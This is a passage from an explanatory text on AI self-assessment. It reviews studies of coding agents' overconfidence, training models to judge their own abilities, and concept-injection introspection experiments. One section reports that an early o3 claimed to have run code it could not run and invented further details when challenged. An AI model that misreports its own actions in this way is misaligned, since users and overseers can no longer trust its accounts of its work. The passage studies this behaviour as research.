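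### A second copy as judge

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 harder repairs from the SWE-bench Pro collection. One instance of a model did the work, and a separate instance of the same model, with its own instructions, estimated the chance of success. The second instance could read files but could not change them or run tests.

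After the work was finished, the estimators predicted success 73 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The true success rates were 35, 22 and 27 per cent. The next table gives the overconfidence at each stage in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding. In a "bug search", the estimator reviews the finished work and is told to look for faults before it gives a percentage.

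| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| A quarter of the way through | 32 | 65 | 31 |
| Halfway | 28 | 58 | 10 |
| Three-quarters through | 12 | 45 | −10 |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Bug search afterwards | 26 | 40 | 20 |

The negative figure shows that language models don't always overstate their chances. Three-quarters of the way through, the Claude estimator put the probability of success at 17 per cent on average, but 27 per cent of the runs went on to succeed. Its estimates at that point barely separated the runs that would succeed from those that would fail, with an AUROC of 0.52 (0.5 is chance). Its confidence had also fallen slightly further on the runs that succeeded than on those that failed.

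Seeing the finished work seemed to make the estimates worse. For all three models, AUROC was a little lower in the ordinary review than before any work had begun, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case the estimator gave a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand, because the repair depended on an exact setting that the model would have trouble finding. After the estimator read a neat-looking repair, which in fact failed, its estimate rose to 82 per cent.

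Asking the models to look for bugs made every one of them less overconfident. In one case, the ordinary reviewer thought a one-line repair to a library catalogue looked sensible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25 per cent chance. This repair also failed. Looking for ways to fail was also the better test in the example of Lisa's car boot.

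The bug search didn't work the same way for all three models, however. With GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good repairs (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). A user could get that benefit more easily by correcting the ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to past results. With Gemini the estimates fell by 18 points for bad repairs and 5 for good ones, and with Claude by 16 and 8. Those estimates would be better at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones, but the sample is too small to be sure of the improvement.

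An estimator that judges another instance's work is, strictly speaking, predicting another agent's success, like a surgeon estimating how an equally trained colleague's operation will go. Favouritism towards their own model can't be the main explanation for the estimators' overconfidence. The GPT estimator rated GPT's repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but the Gemini estimator also rated GPT's repairs higher, by 19 points, and both estimators were overconfident about both models' repairs.

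### Rising and falling confidence

Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more confident during a task, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell. The second study used different models and harder tasks, and it asked an observer for the estimate instead of the model doing the task. It also prompted the observer to look for signs of confusion and to ask whether the approach was sound. In the first study, the model doing the task received only a count of the tool calls it had used and a request for its estimate.

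The two studies also measured confidence at different points in a run. The 2026 study took its last estimate during a run three-quarters of the way through, when the repair was often still incomplete. In the 2025 study, many runs ended well before the 70th tool call, and the researchers carried each run's last estimate forward to the later steps. The averages for those steps therefore include many estimates that models gave just as they were submitting their work. In the 2026 study, too, confidence was higher in the ordinary review of finished work than shortly before the end.

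These two papers don't show which difference matters most. Researchers could test this by stopping the same runs at the same points and asking the working model and a fresh copy the same question.

### Small models and larger ones

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights are public. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer to configure systems, repair programs or process data. Before starting on a set of 100 such tasks, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and GLM-5.2 by 13. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the figures were 41, 24 and 15.

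Much of this gap comes from differences in how often the models succeed. On the easier set, single attempts succeeded 42 per cent of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, 55 per cent for Tmax-9B and 73 per cent for GLM-5.2. Adding each model's overconfidence to these rates gives average predictions of about 80, 77 and 86 per cent, which are much closer together. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 solved it 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

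The researchers also gave each model 32 attempts at every task. Tmax-9B then solved 84 per cent of the easier tasks at least once, more than GLM-5.2 solved in one attempt. This helps only if someone knows which attempt worked. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes when it reviewed them.

Qwen3.5-9B solved 85 per cent of the tasks in the easier set in at least one of its 32 attempts. When the same model tried to pick the attempt most likely to be right, its choice worked on 54 per cent of tasks. GLM-5.2's choices from the same attempts worked on about 65 per cent. Maisy had a more extreme version of this problem at the safe.

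The study compares only one large model with two small ones, one derived from the other, so it can't establish a general rule about size. Its results fit the trend among Claude models in the earlier experiments, but not the lack of a trend among Llama and GPT models.

### Training a model to know its limits

Overconfidence might be a habit that training can correct. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested this with six small models of between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Given a question in mathematics or science, a model had to choose, before answering, whether to solve it alone or pass it to a stronger system. The training went as follows:

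1. The model answers each question five times. The researchers label a mathematics question solvable if any answer is right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three are.
2. The model sees the question again and chooses between solving it and passing it on.
3. In one method, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce the correct label. In the other, reinforcement learning, it writes a short rationale and a choice, and earns +1 if the choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
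4. After training, the researchers measure again which questions the model can solve.

The last step is necessary because training can change the ability that the model is supposed to judge. Models trained to output bare labels kept on average only 34 per cent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 per cent in science, so their old labels described an ability they had largely lost. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept, on average, all of their original performance.

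Reinforcement learning also usually produced better judgements. Yang and colleagues measured this with macro F1, which gives equal weight to both choices, so a model can't score well just by always choosing to solve. For a model with four billion parameters, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, where one of the supervised methods did equally well.

A model can choose to solve about as many questions as it is able to solve and still make many wrong choices on individual questions. After supervised training on rationales from a stronger model, the four-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4 per cent of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8 per cent. But only 79 per cent of its individual choices were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. The version trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8 per cent of its choices right.

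The models might merely have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers gave 722 programming problems to models trained on mathematics or science and compared their choices with an unrelated model's results. When they controlled for the unrelated model's success rate, a model's choices still correlated with its own success rate at between 0.22 and 0.32. When they instead controlled for the model's own success rate, the correlation between its choices and the unrelated model's success rate was below 0.1. The trained models therefore had some information about their own abilities, though correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained.

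The training used short questions with definite answers and a choice between two responses. It may not transfer to long tasks, where the agent has to revise its estimate during the work and an early error can spoil all the later steps.

### Reporting actions that never happened

An overestimate can be an honest mistake about an uncertain future, but a language model may also report actions it never took. In tests that the research group Transluce described in April 2025, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it referred to its own laptop. When users challenged such claims, the model frequently invented more details to defend them.

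One possible explanation is that programmers often write, truthfully, that they have run a program on their machine. A model trained to produce similar text can write the same sentence when it hasn't run anything. This would resemble the case of the expert and the two boxes, in which a model copied the expert's choices without the knowledge behind them. Whatever the cause, estimates of success don't measure this failure, because a model could predict its results perfectly and still misdescribe how it got them.

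*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a related experiment at Anthropic on whether a model takes responsibility for the words in its reply. Researchers showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

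The researchers then repeated the test, but added a pattern that represents bread to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident much less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding a pattern for some other word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the bread pattern after the answer.

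The result closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's. In both, a matching idea came shortly before an event that someone else had caused, and the report of intention depended on the idea. The result also suggests that the model's reports normally draw on something like a record of what it was about to say, which fits the evidence that language models represent some words in advance. Such a record is useful when intact, but when an experimenter falsifies it, the model reports that it intended a word it did not choose.

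### Reporting and steering inner states

The same technique, which Lindsey calls *concept injection*, can test whether a model notices what is going on inside it. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that concept. They then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model identified the concept and reported the injection before writing the word. Otherwise, the model might have inferred the injection from its own output.

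With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In the rest, it missed the injection or failed in some other way. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one, so a positive report was evidence of an injection. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that a correct report may include invented details, such as a description of how the thought felt.

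The typical error here is to report too few injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that training is partly responsible. Before Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights, was trained to be an assistant, it reported an injection in about 42 per cent of trials without one and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so its reports didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. After that training, at a moderate injection strength, it reported 10.8 per cent of real injections and never reported one that wasn't there.

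Researchers then removed a direction in the model's activations that is involved in refusing requests. The model now reported 63.8 per cent of injections, but it also gave false alarms in 7.3 per cent of ordinary trials. It both reported the injection and named the concept correctly in 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6 per cent. Some of the information must have been present all along, kept out of the answers by the model's trained habit of denying inner states. A model's denial that it can do something is therefore also weak evidence.

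Lindsey also reports an experiment on deliberate control, in which models had to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model tested, the activations matched the pattern for that word more strongly on average when the instruction was to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about it had much the same effect as a direct instruction. In some newer models the pattern faded before the final layer, so it had no effect on the written sentence.

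The control was far from complete. Most models still represented the word more strongly than unrelated words when told not to think about it, and results varied greatly between sentences and words. The activations changed with the experimenter's instructions, which shows that a model can follow such an instruction, but not that it would ever choose to control its activations. The experimenter also didn't ask the models how well they had done, so the results can't show whether a model would overstate its ability to steer an inner state.

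### A wrong estimate and a false claim of control

The best-documented way language models overstate their abilities is by predicting too high a chance of success on hard programming tasks. The measured overstatement depends partly on how hard the tasks are, because a model can't overestimate its success rate by more than its failure rate. If two models always predict a 95 per cent chance of success, one that fails 78 tasks in 100 will seem overconfident, while one that fails five in 100 will not. The measurement also depends on the tests used to judge success, because a faulty test that rejects working repairs will make an accurate forecaster look too optimistic.

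None of this yet shows that a model has a false belief about control, because a model can be equally overconfident with or without control. Suppose a coding agent predicts an 80 per cent chance that a fault will be gone by morning, but it is gone on only half of the mornings. The agent is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If nobody else is working on the program, the agent's work raises the chance of a repair from 0 to 50 per cent, so it has considerable control but has overestimated its reliability. If a night-shift engineer repairs half of all faults regardless, and the agent's work adds nothing, the agent has no control.

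An overestimate can also come from a mistake about something other than oneself. Anna may overestimate how often she will catch her train because she thinks the railway is more reliable than it is, though she is right about how much depends on her choice. Similarly, a model may misjudge how hard a repair is even if it is right about what its edits do.

To detect a false claim of control, researchers need estimates of the chance of the result both if the agent acts and if it doesn't. The studies of coding and terminal tasks collected only estimates of the chance of success, which was reasonable because broken software rarely gets fixed unless the agent acts. Alloy and Abramson's students had to judge the difference between the two chances. A student could correctly expect the light to come on after 75 of 100 presses and still be wrong to think that pressing the button turns it on, if the light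 comes on just as often without a press.
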